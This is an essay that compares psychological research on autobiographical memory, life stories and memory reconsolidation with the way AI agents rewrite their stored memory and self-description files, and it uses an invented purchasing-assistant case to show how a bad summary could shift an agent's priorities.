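# Human autobiographical memory as a model for value stability in AI agents

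## What do a person's life story and an AI agent's memory files have in common?

Autobiographical memory is a person's memory of their own life. People draw on it when they explain who they are and what matters to them, and psychologists connect it with the feeling of remaining the same person over the years. But people also forget, fill gaps and tell old events in new ways. Remembering could therefore keep a person's values stable by reminding them of earlier commitments, or it could gradually change those values without the person noticing.

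The same question now arises for some software. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks over many steps, such as searching files, sending messages or placing orders. Some agents keep written notes between sessions, reread them before acting, and rewrite them. When those notes include statements about what the agent should care about, people who rely on the agent have a practical reason to ask what the rewriting does to its priorities. Psychologists have studied the human case for much longer, but how far their findings apply to agents depends on how alike the two kinds of memory are.

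### Memory and the life story

Episodic memory is memory of particular events that a person lived through. Semantic memory is general knowledge, held without recalling the event that taught it. In an example from *The ERP correlates of self-knowledge in ageing*, remembering reading *1984* in Hyde Park yesterday is episodic, while knowing that George Orwell wrote it is semantic.

Semantic memory also covers facts about oneself. A person can know that they once took a holiday in a certain place without being able to relive any of it. *Different Temporal Patterns of Specific and General Autobiographical Memories across the Lifespan* describes a further kind that some researchers propose, a "general" memory that sums up repeated or extended events, such as a whole week of that holiday. Autobiographical memory includes all of these, so it is broader than episodic memory. *Memory integration in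 the autobiographical narratives of individuals with autism* distinguishes the two by defining episodic memory as a memory system and autobiographical memory as a type of content.

Narrative identity is the evolving life story a person uses to give unity and purpose to their past, present and expected future. *Self-Consciousness as a Construction All the Way Down* describes the psychologist Dan McAdams's model of personality, in which broad traits form the bottom layer, goals, plans and values form the next, and the life story forms the last. Because values and the life story belong to different layers, one could in principle change without the other.

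Reconsolidation is a proposed process in which a settled memory becomes changeable after recall and must be stored again. Researchers still dispute when it happens. If it happens often, people may alter their memories by recalling them.

### Values, goals and attitudes

A value, such as fairness or security, is a lasting priority that guides choices across many situations. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who developed the best-known theory of values, lists six features that all values share (Schwartz, 2022). The most useful one here is that values apply beyond specific actions and situations, which distinguishes them from norms and attitudes. For example, liking a particular supplier is an attitude, while fairness, which the European Social Survey (2023) gives as an example of a value, applies to suppliers, colleagues and strangers alike.

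Schwartz describes values as referring to "desirable goals", which can mislead because he means abstract aims. In the narrower, ordinary sense, a goal is a particular outcome that a person or agent is pursuing, such as getting a machine part delivered by Friday. Unlike a value such as fairness, a goal in this sense can be completed.

Values hold across situations, yet they influence an action only when the situation makes them relevant. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* reconciles these two facts by distinguishing value traits, a value's lasting importance to someone, from value states, the values active at a given moment. A single act is therefore weak evidence about a value, since someone who cares about fairness can still behave unfairly when rushed.

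Value stability means that the priorities shown by a person's choices stay the same. *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* explores whether people see their own values as stable or changing across the lifespan. Those perceptions are part of a person's life story, and they could be sincere but wrong about the priorities that the person's choices show.

### How an agent remembers

A language model's general knowledge and dispositions are stored in its weights, the numbers set during training. Developers cannot update weights quickly. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) say this is why memory matters so much for agents, because it lets a system adapt while its model stays the same.

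During a session, the model works from the text in its context window, which includes its instructions, the user's messages and the results of any tools it has used. The next session starts without that text unless the system has saved some of it to a memory store. This store is text or a database outside the model's weights that the agent can reread in later sessions.

The arrangement is easy to inspect in OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, because it consists of plain text files. Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University that runs several of these agents, describes the layout in *OpenClaw AI Agents*. Daily logs record what happened, MEMORY.md holds what the agent has kept for the long term, and SOUL.md covers its personality, values and style of communication. SOUL.md is a self-description file, a stored text, loaded at each session, that describes who the agent is and what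 it cares about. Other systems also use self-description files. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, loads its SOUL.md at the very start of the model's instructions.

OpenClaw's *Default AGENTS.md*, a file of operating rules, describes the agent as "a fresh instance each session" whose continuity depends on its files. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* instructs the agent to update its self-description as it learns who it is, and to tell the user when it does. The self-description therefore has two conflicting purposes, to keep the agent's character stable and to record changes in it.

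The whole cycle fits in two equations, which Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes as follows:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$, for example a request to order a part. The function $R$ retrieves text that seems relevant from the memory store $M_t$. The model $\pi$, with weights $\theta$, uses the input, the retrieved text and the current goals $g_t$ to produce an action $a_t$. The function $U$ then uses the action, the feedback $o_t$ from the world and any reward signal $r_t$ to update the store to $M_{t+1}$, which the agent uses for its next action.

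In these equations, the memory $M$ has a time index and the weights $\theta$ do not. So if the same agent with the same goals handles the same request differently in March than in January, the difference must come from memory, apart from chance variation in the model's output.

Du stresses that $U$ not only adds lines to a file but also summarises, removes duplicates, settles contradictions and deletes. Some of these operations turn episodes into general statements, much as people do. In Du's example, a user corrects the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the store then records that this user prefers day before month. That generalisation seems reasonable, since three episodes support it.

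Rewriting, in which the model replaces stored memory text with a new version, has become a product feature. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that Anthropic was adding a scheduled process called "dreaming" to its agent platform. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), developers can let the process update memory automatically or review the changes first. Anthropic's technical documentation, *Dreams*, describes a job that takes an existing memory store and up to 100 session transcripts and produces a separate new store. The job merges duplicates and replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value. It doesn't change the old store, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one if they choose.

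OpenClaw has a process of the same name that works differently. According to OpenClaw's *Dreaming*, it runs at three in the morning by default and edits MEMORY.md directly, after saving the previous version. The model decides which entries to add, merge or supersede, but does not write replacement prose. The system also rejects any rewrite that removes more than a quarter of the earlier entries. That limit applies to each rewrite separately, so it doesn't limit the total loss over many rewrites. Ten rewrites in a row that each removed a full quarter would leave under 6% of the original entries (0.75 to the tenth power is about 0.056). This is a worst case, and nothing suggests that it is typical.

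A person's life story and an AI agent's memory files are both selective accounts of the past that mix episodes with generalisations. In both cases, whoever consults the account to decide how to act can also edit it.

### A purchasing assistant

An invented case shows what can go wrong. A company sets up a purchasing assistant, and a manager adds the instruction "treat small suppliers fairly" to its memory store. For several weeks the assistant asks small suppliers for quotes, gives them as much time to reply as it gives large ones, and sometimes accepts a slightly higher price. Then a machine breaks down, and a part has to arrive by eight the next morning. A small supplier has not yet replied, so the assistant takes the cheapest offer it has, which is from a large distributor. The log records the price, the deadline and the missing quote. A week later, a rewriting step shortens the entry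 to "prefers the cheapest offer", leaving out the deadline and the missing quote.

The summary is based on a real event but is still wrong. It leaves out the deadline and presents one event as a habit, whereas Du's date-format entry was based on at least three. It also doesn't say whose preference it describes. OpenClaw's default rules put the user's preferences in one file and the agent's decisions in another, so a system like that could easily record the sentence as the company's wish, though the company never expressed it.

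To see what has changed, we have to distinguish between the record of what happened, the story told about it, and the values shown in behavior.

| Moment | Record | Story | Conduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary weeks | Log of quotes and orders | "Treat small suppliers fairly" | Waits for small suppliers' quotes |
| Rushed order | Accurate entry, deadline included | Same as before | One departure, under pressure |
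| After the summary | Same log, if the system keeps it | "Prefers the cheapest offer" | Nothing new yet |
| Next order, no deadline | Another accurate entry | "Prefers the cheapest offer" | Could go either way |

Only the story changed when the system wrote the summary. The rushed order was a lapse in conduct, but one choice under a deadline is weak evidence of a lasting priority. The next ordinary order is better evidence. If the assistant takes the cheapest offer when it has plenty of time, and does so again the week after, the priorities it acts on have shifted. The log of those later orders will seem to confirm the summary that caused them. If the assistant keeps waiting for quotes, the story is false but has done no harm so far. If the system deletes the log after writing the summary, the record is lost too, and nobody can trace the mistake back to a broken machine.

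If the manager's original instruction is in the same store as the new summary, the two entries conflict, and a rule that replaces contradicted entries with the latest value could keep the wrong one. Anthropic's process might well catch this error because it also rereads transcripts, where the deadline would still be visible. If the instruction is in a file that the rewriting process never changes, it would survive word for word, but the assistant would still have to weigh it against the summary.

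The nearest published examples of the first half of this story are also hypothetical. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a liking for mildly spicy food that successive rewrites turn into a love of very spicy food. Researchers have measured the second half, in which a stored preference alters behavior. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that stored preferences such as cost-consciousness shifted agents' actions in contexts where those preferences did not apply.

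For example, a shop owner who thinks of herself as loyal to local suppliers might buy from cheaper ones elsewhere during one bad month, and years later describe it as the time she learned to be hard-headed. Her invoices are the record, her later account is the story, and the orders she places next are the conduct.

### Three candidate patterns

Memory may anchor people's values by reminding them of earlier commitments, so that they keep holding those commitments and acting on them. *ICD-11 Personality Disorder*, which argues that narrative identity is clinically important, says that the life story gives people a sense of continuity and stability. But a person's priorities can change while their story still feels continuous, so a sense of stability doesn't show that their values are stable. In an agent, the anchor would be a self-description file that the system reloads unchanged at every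 session.

Alternatively, memory may change values. *Episodic Memories in Anxiety Disorders* cites evidence that the content of autobiographical memories changes each time they are retrieved, extended with general knowledge, and reconsolidated. This evidence is about what people remember, so it doesn't by itself show that what they care about changes too. The equivalent process in an agent is writing each new summary from the previous one.

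Values might also rest mainly on something other than memory. *Sameness and the self* draws on studies of patients with episodic amnesia who can still describe their own traits and still feel they are the same person. Knowledge of one's traits is itself a form of semantic memory, so these cases are evidence against episodic memory as the foundation, but they don't rule out other kinds of memory. In an agent, the obvious alternative to memory is the weights.

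In the first two patterns, memory influences what the agent does, and the main difference may be whether the text it rereads has changed. One assistant could combine all these patterns, with its honesty coming from its weights, its fairness from a fixed file and its preference for low prices from a bad summary.

These accounts make different predictions, so they can be tested. If memory was the anchor, erasing the purchasing assistant's memory store should make its treatment of small suppliers less steady. If the weights were the anchor, little should change. If memory revises values, altering a single entry should shift the assistant's conduct to match across many kinds of purchase. Restoring the original text is a further test, though the result may not be simple. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes one run in which restoring an agent's original self-description left its responses almost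 as far from their starting point as before, possibly because of the memories it had accumulated in the meantime.

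## How does remembering hold a sense of self together?

The psychologist Martin Conway and his colleagues proposed that people's present goals influence what they remember, and that what they remember limits what they can believe about themselves. Dan McAdams starts instead with the story that people make out of their memories. Both accounts make it plausible that remembering helps keep a person's values steady, but whether it does is harder to show, because someone with steady values would probably tell a steady story anyway.

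### How goals select memories

*The Construction of Autobiographical Memories in the Self-Memory System* (Conway and Pleydell-Pearce, 2000) describes autobiographical memories as temporary mental constructions. On this view, people recalling a holiday put the memory together at that moment, using knowledge about their lives held at several levels of detail, rather than replaying a finished memory they had stored.

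The most general level is an outline of the whole life, which *The Self and Autobiographical Memory* (Conway, Singer and Tagini, 2004) added to the original model. Below it come lifetime periods, such as graduate school or the early years of a marriage, and then general events, such as driving to class in the mornings, an example from *The Importance of Memory Specificity and Memory Coherence for the Self*. The most detailed level consists of sights, sounds and feelings from moments that lasted seconds, minutes or hours. A deliberate search usually begins with a general event. If someone asked the shop owner from the earlier example why she buys from local suppliers, she might think of the weekly deliveries from a nearby dairy, place them in her first years in business, and only then recall the morning when the driver got through the snow.

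The memory she arrives at depends partly on what Conway calls the working self, meaning her active goals and the mental processes that pursue them. Each goal includes a standard, a way to measure how far the world is from that standard, and plans for changing the distance. While she pursues a goal, these processes hold back memories that would distract her, but if something blocks the goal, they start a search through her past. Goals also affect what she can recall later. Conway and colleagues think that people form episodic memories when they move from one goal to another, and that they quickly lose most of these memories but keep the ones that matter to their goals for longer.

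Conway and colleagues' model places values in the "conceptual self", together with attitudes, beliefs and general ideas about what one is like. This knowledge doesn't depend on any dated event, but it is connected to events that illustrate it. The working self uses this knowledge to organise its goals, which then make some memories easier to recall than others. This creates a loop in which the shop owner's loyalty shapes her goals, her goals bring the snowy morning to mind, and that memory confirms that she is loyal. Conway's *Memory and the Self* (2005) likewise describes self and memory as influencing each other.

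Du's equations for an AI agent have no such loop at retrieval, because the goals enter only later, when the model chooses an action. A developer could build a system that includes the goal in its memory queries, which would be closer to Conway's model.

### Fitting the facts and fitting the self

Conway and colleagues argue that memory has to meet two demands that can conflict. One is correspondence, or keeping a record that matches what happened. Someone who couldn't remember locking the front door would keep going back to lock it and never leave. The other is coherence, or keeping a stable picture of oneself over time. They illustrate the conflict with Funes, a Jorge Luis Borges character who can't forget anything and ends up overwhelmed by detail.

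In the short term, correspondence matters most, because people need to know how far they have got with their current goals. Once a goal is finished or abandoned, the few episodes that survive become attached to longer-lasting knowledge and mainly support coherence. For example, a man who thinks of himself as practical rather than intellectual may recall bad memories of university more easily than good ones. Conway and colleagues also say that the working self may distort or suppress memories that undermine a person's current view of themselves.

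People can revise their life stories only within limits. Köber and Habermas (2017) point out in *How stable is the personal past?* that other people remember the same events, so a life story has to survive comparison with their memories. They add that people can't plausibly alter dates, places and who was present, but can change interpretations much more easily. This leaves quite a lot of room to revise what a past event showed about someone's values, since that is nearly always a matter of interpretation.

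In Conway's model, memories tend to fit the *present* self, so coherence doesn't guarantee that values stay stable. If the shop owner gradually came to care more about low prices, memories of good bargains would come to mind more readily, and she might feel that she had always been hard-headed. (A later section discusses whether people do misremember their earlier attitudes in this way.) Coherence may therefore preserve her values, or it may preserve only her feeling of being the same.

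### How values enter the story

The three levels of McAdams's model develop at different ages. Traits come first, and McAdams and Olson (2010) trace them to differences in temperament in the first months of life. Goals and values follow during childhood, and the life story comes last. McAdams describes a person at these three levels as an actor, an agent and an author. The author explains why the actor behaves as it does and why the agent wants what it wants.

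On this account, a life story gives reasons for values the person already holds. Köber and Habermas say that children can't yet construct a life story and that the ability develops during adolescence and early adulthood. So if a ten-year-old has any steady priorities, something else must keep them steady. A life story might still help keep priorities steady later, when an adult has to choose between commitments or explain a change of direction.

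Particular memories connect the story to the values. Jefferson Singer, one of Conway's co-authors, studies what he calls self-defining memories. These are vivid, emotionally intense, often rehearsed, and linked to similar memories and to a lasting concern or unresolved conflict. A vivid memory isn't necessarily self-defining. In the 2004 paper, one co-author remembers exactly where he was when he heard about the attack on the World Trade Center, but says the memory has little to do with the themes of his own life.

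Conway and colleagues explain how such memories form using a theory by the psychologist Silvan Tomkins. A person has an experience with an emotional pattern, such as being let down and then helped by someone unexpected. Later experiences with the same pattern become linked to it, and eventually the person forms a general rule for what to expect and how to respond. A self-defining memory is a specific episode that stands for that rule. The shop owner's snowy morning might stand for the rule that help comes from the people nearby.

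Memories of this kind can also guide action. The psychologist David Pillemer, in *Momentous Events, Vivid Memories* (1998), describes how people use specific episodes as directives. Some episodes remind them why they hold a belief, and others serve as precedents when a similar situation comes up. This is probably the most direct way remembering could stabilise a value, because a remembered episode could bring the value to mind at the moment of choosing. The shop owner might not otherwise think of loyalty when a distributor makes a cheap offer, but may remember the driver in the snow and turn the offer down.

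The evidence that this happens is limited. Singer and others reported in 2002 that students who saw more personal growth in their memories of community service put more emphasis on goals of caring for others and for the next generation. The memories may have strengthened these goals, but the result fits equally well with students who already had such goals seeing more growth in their memories.

### Do people tell the same story twice?

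A life story that changed completely every few years could do little to keep a person's sense of self steady, so several research groups have asked the same people to tell their stories again after months or years.

In *Continuity and change in the life story*, McAdams, Bauer and colleagues (2006) had first-year and final-year college students write detailed accounts of ten key scenes from their lives, then do so again three months and three years later. Köber and Habermas report that 22.5% of the events reappeared after three months and 17.2% after three years, or about two of the ten scenes per student, on average.

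Nearly all of the turnover found after three years was already there after three months, and few people change who they are that quickly. A more likely explanation than an unstable life story is that most people have many events that would do as a "key scene" and pick different ones on different days. The wording of the question matters too. When Bauer and colleagues asked women for their earliest memory, a question with only one right answer, once a year over four years, 82% named the same event throughout.

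Köber and Habermas ran a longer study in Germany with 164 people in six age groups. The four younger groups were 8, 12, 16 and 20 years old when it began in 2003, and two adult groups, aged about 40 and 65, joined in 2007. At each meeting, participants wrote their seven most important memories on cards, then spent about fifteen minutes telling their life story to explain how they had become who they were. Each meeting had a new interviewer. Coders then counted how many of the memories on the cards, and how many segments of the life stories, reappeared in later years.

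| Age at the later telling | Memories repeated after 4 years | Narrative segments repeated after 4 years | Memories repeated after 8 years | Narrative segments repeated after 8 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 16% | 27% | 3% | 9% |
| 20 | 25% | 34% | 17% | 20% |
| 24 | 29% | 41% | 10% | 24% |
| 28 | 34% | 58% | 21% | 39% |
| 44 | 36% | 60% | not measured | not measured |
| 69 | 45% | 63% | not measured | not measured |

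The four-year columns compare 2007 with 2011. Older people repeated more of their earlier material, and whole narratives were more stable than lists of important memories. Part of the age difference arises because four new years are a much larger share of a 16-year-old's life than of a 69-year-old's and push out more of the old material. Stability still increased with age after Köber and Habermas corrected for this.

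A person can drop an event from the list without forgetting it. One participant, called Benjamin in the study, put karate among his seven most important memories in 2003 and 2007. In 2011 it no longer ranked among the seven he put on the cards, but he still talked about it when he told his life story.

Some of the stability also has little to do with the individual. After adjustment for age, 42% of the events that most people in a culture expect to have at a certain age, such as starting school or getting married, reappeared among the important memories after four years, compared with 31% of other events. In the life narratives the figures were 65% and 52%, though that gap is partly because coders counted a culturally expected event as repeated if it came up in a single clause, but required two clauses for any other event. Many people with very different values would have narratives that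 are stable because they keep returning to school, graduation and marriage.

Themes are closer to values than events are. The two main themes in this research are agency, which covers mastery, achievement and independence, and communion, which covers love, friendship and care. The same theme can return in a different episode. One year the shop owner might talk about the dairy driver, and four years later she might talk about a neighbour who lent her a van. Both episodes would count as communion. McAdams and colleagues found moderate continuity in agency and personal growth, and substantial continuity in the accounts' emotional tone and complexity, even though most of the episodes had changed.

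Later studies also found that themes last to some extent, but differed on which ones. Sengsavang, Pratt and colleagues (2018), in *The life story from age 26 to 32*, asked 72 people for three scenes at both ages and found moderate stability overall. According to Kemper, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Agency and Communion in Brief Entire Life Narratives Across the Life Span*, the students in McAdams's study were consistent in agency but not in communion, while the adults in Sengsavang's showed the reverse. Using the same German project as Köber and Habermas, Kemper and her colleagues extended the follow-up to twelve years, with 172 people. Both themes were moderately stable over four and eight years, and communion still showed modest stability after twelve.

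The themes seem to change even less in late middle age. For *Agency and Communion Across Nine Years of Middle Adulthood*, Ture, Lam and colleagues (2026) interviewed 128 adults at about ages 55, 60 and 65, coded 1,913 scenes, and found no significant change within individuals in either theme.

Roughly speaking, themes last longer than episodes, but the figures for the two can't be compared directly. For events, researchers report the percentage that reappeared. For themes, Kemper and colleagues report rank-order stability, which measures whether people who told more communal stories than others at one time still did so later, even if everyone's stories had become less communal. Themes are also very broad categories, so a theme has many more chances to reappear than a single event does.

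### Can people do without a story?

All of these participants produced a life story because a researcher asked them for one. The philosopher Galen Strawson doubts that everybody has one the rest of the time. In *Against Narrativity* (2004), he disputes the claims that people normally experience their lives as a story and that they ought to. He thinks that some people naturally experience themselves as something that was there in the past and will be there in the future, and that others don't. He calls the second group "Episodic" and counts himself among them, though the term has nothing to do with having more or better episodic memory. Strawson knows the facts of his past and remembers some of it from the inside, but he has little interest in it and no sense of it as a narrative.

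Strawson denies that Episodic people are shallow or unreliable. The past can shape someone without their thinking about it, just as years of practice shape a musician's playing even if the musician remembers none of the sessions. His example of an Episodic person who was good at friendship is Montaigne, who also complained of a terrible memory. Strawson adds that storytelling has a drawback, since people who keep retelling their past tend to smooth and improve it.

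The best-known reply to Strawson comes from Marya Schechtman, who had argued in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996) that people become persons by understanding their lives in narrative form. This narrative is mostly implicit and people need not tell it to themselves, but they should be able to explain parts of it when asked, and it has to fit the basic facts. In her reply, *Stories, Lives, and Basic Survival* (2007), she separated two requirements. To be a person, someone has to recognise that their past actions can bind them now and that their present actions will affect them later. To have a continuing self in a richer sense, they also have to identify emotionally with their past and future. Strawson presumably pays his debts and saves for retirement, so he meets the first requirement even if he doesn't meet the second.

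Strawson had anticipated part of this. If making coffee counts as a narrative because the steps have to come in the right order, he said, then the claim that we live by narratives is trivial. Schechtman's version isn't quite that weak, since debts and promises last for years. But it keeps only the knowledge of one's commitments, which a person can have without a life story in McAdams's sense. A shop owner who promised to buy from a dairy all winter needs to remember the promise, but she doesn't need to see it as part of a story about how she developed.

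Strawson's evidence is mostly his own experience and that of writers he finds congenial. If he describes himself accurately, this is enough to refute a claim about everyone, but it doesn't show how common such people are. The longitudinal studies can't show that either. Köber and Habermas themselves call complete life narratives rare, and say that people far more often tell each other about single important events.

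### Stabilising values or accompanying them

Suppose the shop owner tells communal stories at 40 and again at 48, and buys locally the whole time. Her stories may have kept her loyal. But if she was loyal for some other reason, Conway's model predicts the same result, because she would keep recalling memories that suited her goals. Either explanation would account for the finding that themes persist.

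An older experiment that Conway and colleagues describe makes the second explanation more plausible. In 1992 Demorest and Alexander coded the themes in people's significant memories, and a month later had the same people invent fictional scenarios. The themes overlapped strikingly. Since the scenarios had never happened, their themes can't have come from the events in them, so people seem to bring their own themes to whatever they are telling. Past experiences may still have created the themes in the first place, and Conway and colleagues think that themes, once formed, affect people's goals.

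There is also some evidence that stories follow changes in people's lives. In the study by Sengsavang and colleagues, participants who had become parents by age 32 showed especially clear increases in communion and positive tone. Parenthood more plausibly changed their stories than the reverse. The new role may have changed what mattered to them, and their stories with it, or it may only have changed what they had to talk about.

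Köber and Habermas rated how well the younger participants' life narratives showed how and why they had developed. In the most interesting result for the stabilising view, narratives that did this better in 2003 were more stable four and eight years later, even after allowing for age and the share of culturally expected events. Their explanation is that someone who can say how she changed doesn't have to edit out who she used to be. They give the example of an insecure student who becomes confident during a semester abroad. If she can explain the change, both the insecurity and the semester can stay in her story. Otherwise she may drop them to appear consistent. The effect didn't appear in the analysis that included the adult groups, so it may be limited to young people or may need a larger sample to detect.

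Similarly, Habermas and Köber (2015) found that disruptions in life had less effect on people's feeling of being the same person when they reasoned about their past in this way. This reasoning protects the student's story and her sense of being herself, but she has still changed. A good explanation of how someone's priorities shifted can make their story more stable by accounting for the change.

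The evidence links life stories with fairly stable people, but it doesn't yet show that the stories make them stable. These studies mostly measured features of the stories themselves, or people's answers about their well-being, rather than the choices people made. A better test would start with people who act on the same priorities but have more or less developed stories about them, then check years later whose choices had changed. If those with more developed stories had stayed closer to their original priorities, that would be a reason to think the stories helped keep them stable.

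## Does recalling a memory change it?

Participants in Köber and Habermas's project recalled their life stories for researchers every few years. If recalling a memory changes it, each interview may have altered the memories that participants drew on in the next one. But recall may also strengthen memories, so the interviews could have made the stories more stable.

The popular view is that memories change every time we recall them. According to National Geographic's *Rewriting fearful memories by bringing them back to mind*, "Memories aren't just written once, but every time we remember them." The article was about a 2010 experiment by Schiller, Monfils and colleagues. Their paper, *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms*, sums up the idea that "our memory reflects our last retrieval of it" rather than the original event.

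In Du's equations for an AI agent, reading the memory store and rewriting it are separate steps, so an agent can read the same note a hundred times and leave every word as it was. The popular claim is that people can't do this, because for them reading always involves rewriting. (Some developers have even named agent memory systems after reconsolidation.)

This question covers two claims. The biological claim is that recall triggers reconsolidation, which leaves the stored memory unstable for a while. The behavioural claim is that people who have recalled something once recall it differently the next time. Either claim could be true without the other, because people's accounts could change for reasons unrelated to unstable storage, and a memory could become unstable and then settle again unchanged.

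### A reminder and a drug

New memories are fragile and become stable over the following hours, a process called consolidation. If researchers give an animal a drug or an electric shock to the brain soon after it learns something, the animal often forgets what it learned, but the same treatment a day later usually leaves the memory intact. For a long time, the standard view was that each memory consolidated only once.

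A 1968 experiment by Misanin, Miller and Lewis suggested that recalling a memory can make it vulnerable to disruption again. As *Memory reconsolidation in aversive and appetitive settings* describes it, they taught animals to associate a burst of white noise with a shock to the feet. An electric shock to the brain disrupted the memory if it came immediately after this training, but not if it came a day later. When they played the noise again just before the delayed brain shock, however, that shock also disrupted the memory.

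Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux revived the idea in 2000 with a more precise experiment. On the first day they trained rats to fear a tone by following it with a shock to the feet, until the rats froze at the tone. The next day they played the tone again to half of the rats, without the shock. They then injected either anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making new proteins, or the same liquid without the drug. The injection went into the part of the amygdala that researchers think stores this kind of fear. On the third day they played the tone to all the rats and measured how much they froze.

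Hupbach, Gomez and colleagues (2007), in *Reconsolidation of episodic memories*, summarise the main result, and *The surprising subtleties of changing fear memory* adds the effect of timing:

| Reminder tone | Injection | Fear at the later test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Drug, shortly after the tone | Strongly reduced |
| Yes | Liquid without the drug | Still present |
| No | Drug | Still present |
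| Yes | Drug, six hours after the tone | Still present |

The drug had an effect only after a reminder (third row), so it wasn't simply damaging the amygdala or wiping out any fear stored there. The last row suggests that the memory was vulnerable for a few hours at most. Fear was intact four hours after the reminder and the drug, and had faded only by the next day. One would expect this if the drug had prevented the memory from being stored again rather than making the rats calmer. Nader and colleagues got the same result when they waited fourteen days before the reminder.

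The rats in the second row also heard the tone, so their memories should have become unstable too, but they were still afraid the next day. Apparently, the brain can reopen a memory and store it again without any change that shows up in behaviour. So even if every recall did reopen a memory, the popular claim that every recall rewrites it wouldn't follow, because something else has to happen while the memory is open.

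### When does a memory reopen?

Recall alone doesn't seem to be enough even to reopen a memory. *An integrative model of perseverative thinking* (2025) states that the stored trace must also become unstable. Surprise, a mismatch between what someone expects and what happens, can make it unstable. For Nader's rats, hearing the tone without the shock was a mismatch.

A bigger surprise isn't necessarily more likely to change a memory. A registered report from 2026, *The Use of Behavioral Reconsolidation Interference in Depressive Disorders*, cites considerable evidence that large mismatches tend to create a separate new memory and leave the old one alone. *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales* suggests that to update the old memory, the brain has to treat it and the new experience as having the same underlying cause. Suppose the shop owner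 from the earlier examples remembers the dairy driver who got through the snow. If nothing contradicts the memory, it would probably stay closed to change. If she learns that the driver came a day later than she thought, she might update it. If the dairy cheats her ten years later, she may form a new memory and keep the old one.

A memory's age and strength also matter. *Lack of drug-induced post-retrieval amnesia for auditory fear memories in rats* (Luyten, Schnell and colleagues, 2021) cites several animal studies in which old or strong memories were harder or impossible to disrupt after a reminder. Nader's effect survived a two-week delay, so the limit isn't sharp, but most memories in a life story are much older than two weeks. If the limits found in rats apply to people, Singer's self-defining memories would be among the hardest to reopen, since people have often rehearsed them for decades.

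These conditions make the theory more plausible, because an animal whose memories became unstable at every reminder would constantly risk losing what it knew. They also make the theory hard to test. Researchers can't directly observe a human memory becoming unstable, as *The surprising subtleties of changing fear memory* points out, so they infer it from the result. If a treatment works, they conclude that the memory became unstable, but if it fails, the memory may simply have stayed stable. Unless researchers can specify beforehand which reminders will make a memory unstable, a single failure is only weak evidence against the theory.

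*Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* (2022) reports a laboratory's failed attempt to replicate its own earlier study of what makes a memory unstable.

### Do the drug results hold up?

Luyten and colleagues wanted to produce Nader's effect reliably so that they could study it. They expected this to be easy because the literature reported many large effects and almost no failures. They ran seven experiments with rats: four with the blood-pressure drug propranolol, two with rapamycin, and one with anisomycin and a similar drug, cycloheximide. None of the drugs made the rats less afraid after a reminder. The combined data were about ten times more likely if the drugs had no such effect than if they had one.

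This doesn't quite refute Nader, partly because Luyten and colleagues gave the drugs to the whole body rather than injecting them into the amygdala. In a check on cycloheximide, rats given the drug straight after training should have had a weaker fear memory, but they froze more than the others. The drug did have some effect, since it disrupted the rats' memory that the tone had become safe. Still, if it can't reliably block ordinary consolidation in this setup, its failure to block reconsolidation is less surprising.

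*Interfering With Contextual Fear Memories by Post-reactivation Administration of Propranolol in Mice* reports similar trouble. After propranolol failed in several experiments, the researchers suspected that their reminders weren't making the memory open to change. They tried anisomycin, the drug Nader had used, and found no effect with that either. This result fits their suspicion and, equally well, an effect that is weaker than the published record suggests. Schroyens, Sigwald and colleagues (2020), in *Reactivation-Dependent Amnesia for Contextual Fear Memories*, reported evidence of publication bias in this field, which would help explain why Luyten and colleagues had found so few published failures.

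Researchers also disagree about whether the drugs, when they do work, erase a memory or only make it inaccessible. In *Rescue of long-term memory after reconsolidation blockade*, rats lost their fear of a place after a reminder and anisomycin, but a single reminder shock brought it back. By contrast, *Memory retrieval, reconsolidation, and extinction* describes work in which the drug prevented fear from returning, either with time or after a new shock. If lost memories can return, "rewriting" is the wrong word for at least some of these results.

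Anisomycin is too toxic to give to people in the doses that these experiments need, so human studies have relied on propranolol, which is safe and may affect protein production indirectly. Luyten and colleagues cite early studies in which propranolol, combined with a reminder, reduced fear in volunteers and in people with a spider phobia. Later results were less encouraging. *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation* reports that volunteers learned to fear a picture of a spider or a gun, and that propranolol after a reminder made no measurable difference to their fear the next day. *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression* found that the drug lowered fear only while it was in the body, which means it changed how people felt without changing the stored memory.

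### Can new information replace an old fear?

Schiller and colleagues tried to change human memories without drugs. They reasoned that if a reminder makes a memory changeable, new information presented at the right moment might become part of it. On the first day, they showed volunteers two coloured squares and gave a mild shock to the wrist on 38% of the trials with one of them. They measured fear by changes in the skin's electrical conductance, which rises when people sweat.

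On the second day, Schiller and colleagues showed the squares repeatedly without any shocks, a procedure called extinction. Extinction reduces fear, but the fear often returns, probably because people form a competing memory and keep the original. One group of 20 saw the shock-related square once, ten minutes before extinction began. Another group of 23 saw it six hours before, and a third group of 22 had no reminder. On the third day, fear returned in the six-hour and no-reminder groups but not in the ten-minute group. About a year later, the researchers tested 19 of the original 65 people after giving them a few more shocks, and found the same pattern.

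Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020), in *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*, set out to repeat the experiment with a much larger sample and a plan that the journal *Cortex* reviewed in advance. *The three R's of scientific integrity* (McIntosh and Chambers, 2020) describes a discrepancy they noticed soon after they began. Schiller and colleagues had reported excluding 8% of their participants for not learning or unlearning the fear properly, but the same rules would have excluded about three-quarters of the first 35 people in the replication. The original team had in fact excluded around half of everyone they enrolled, many of them on what Schiller called "a judgment call" after looking at the first days' data.

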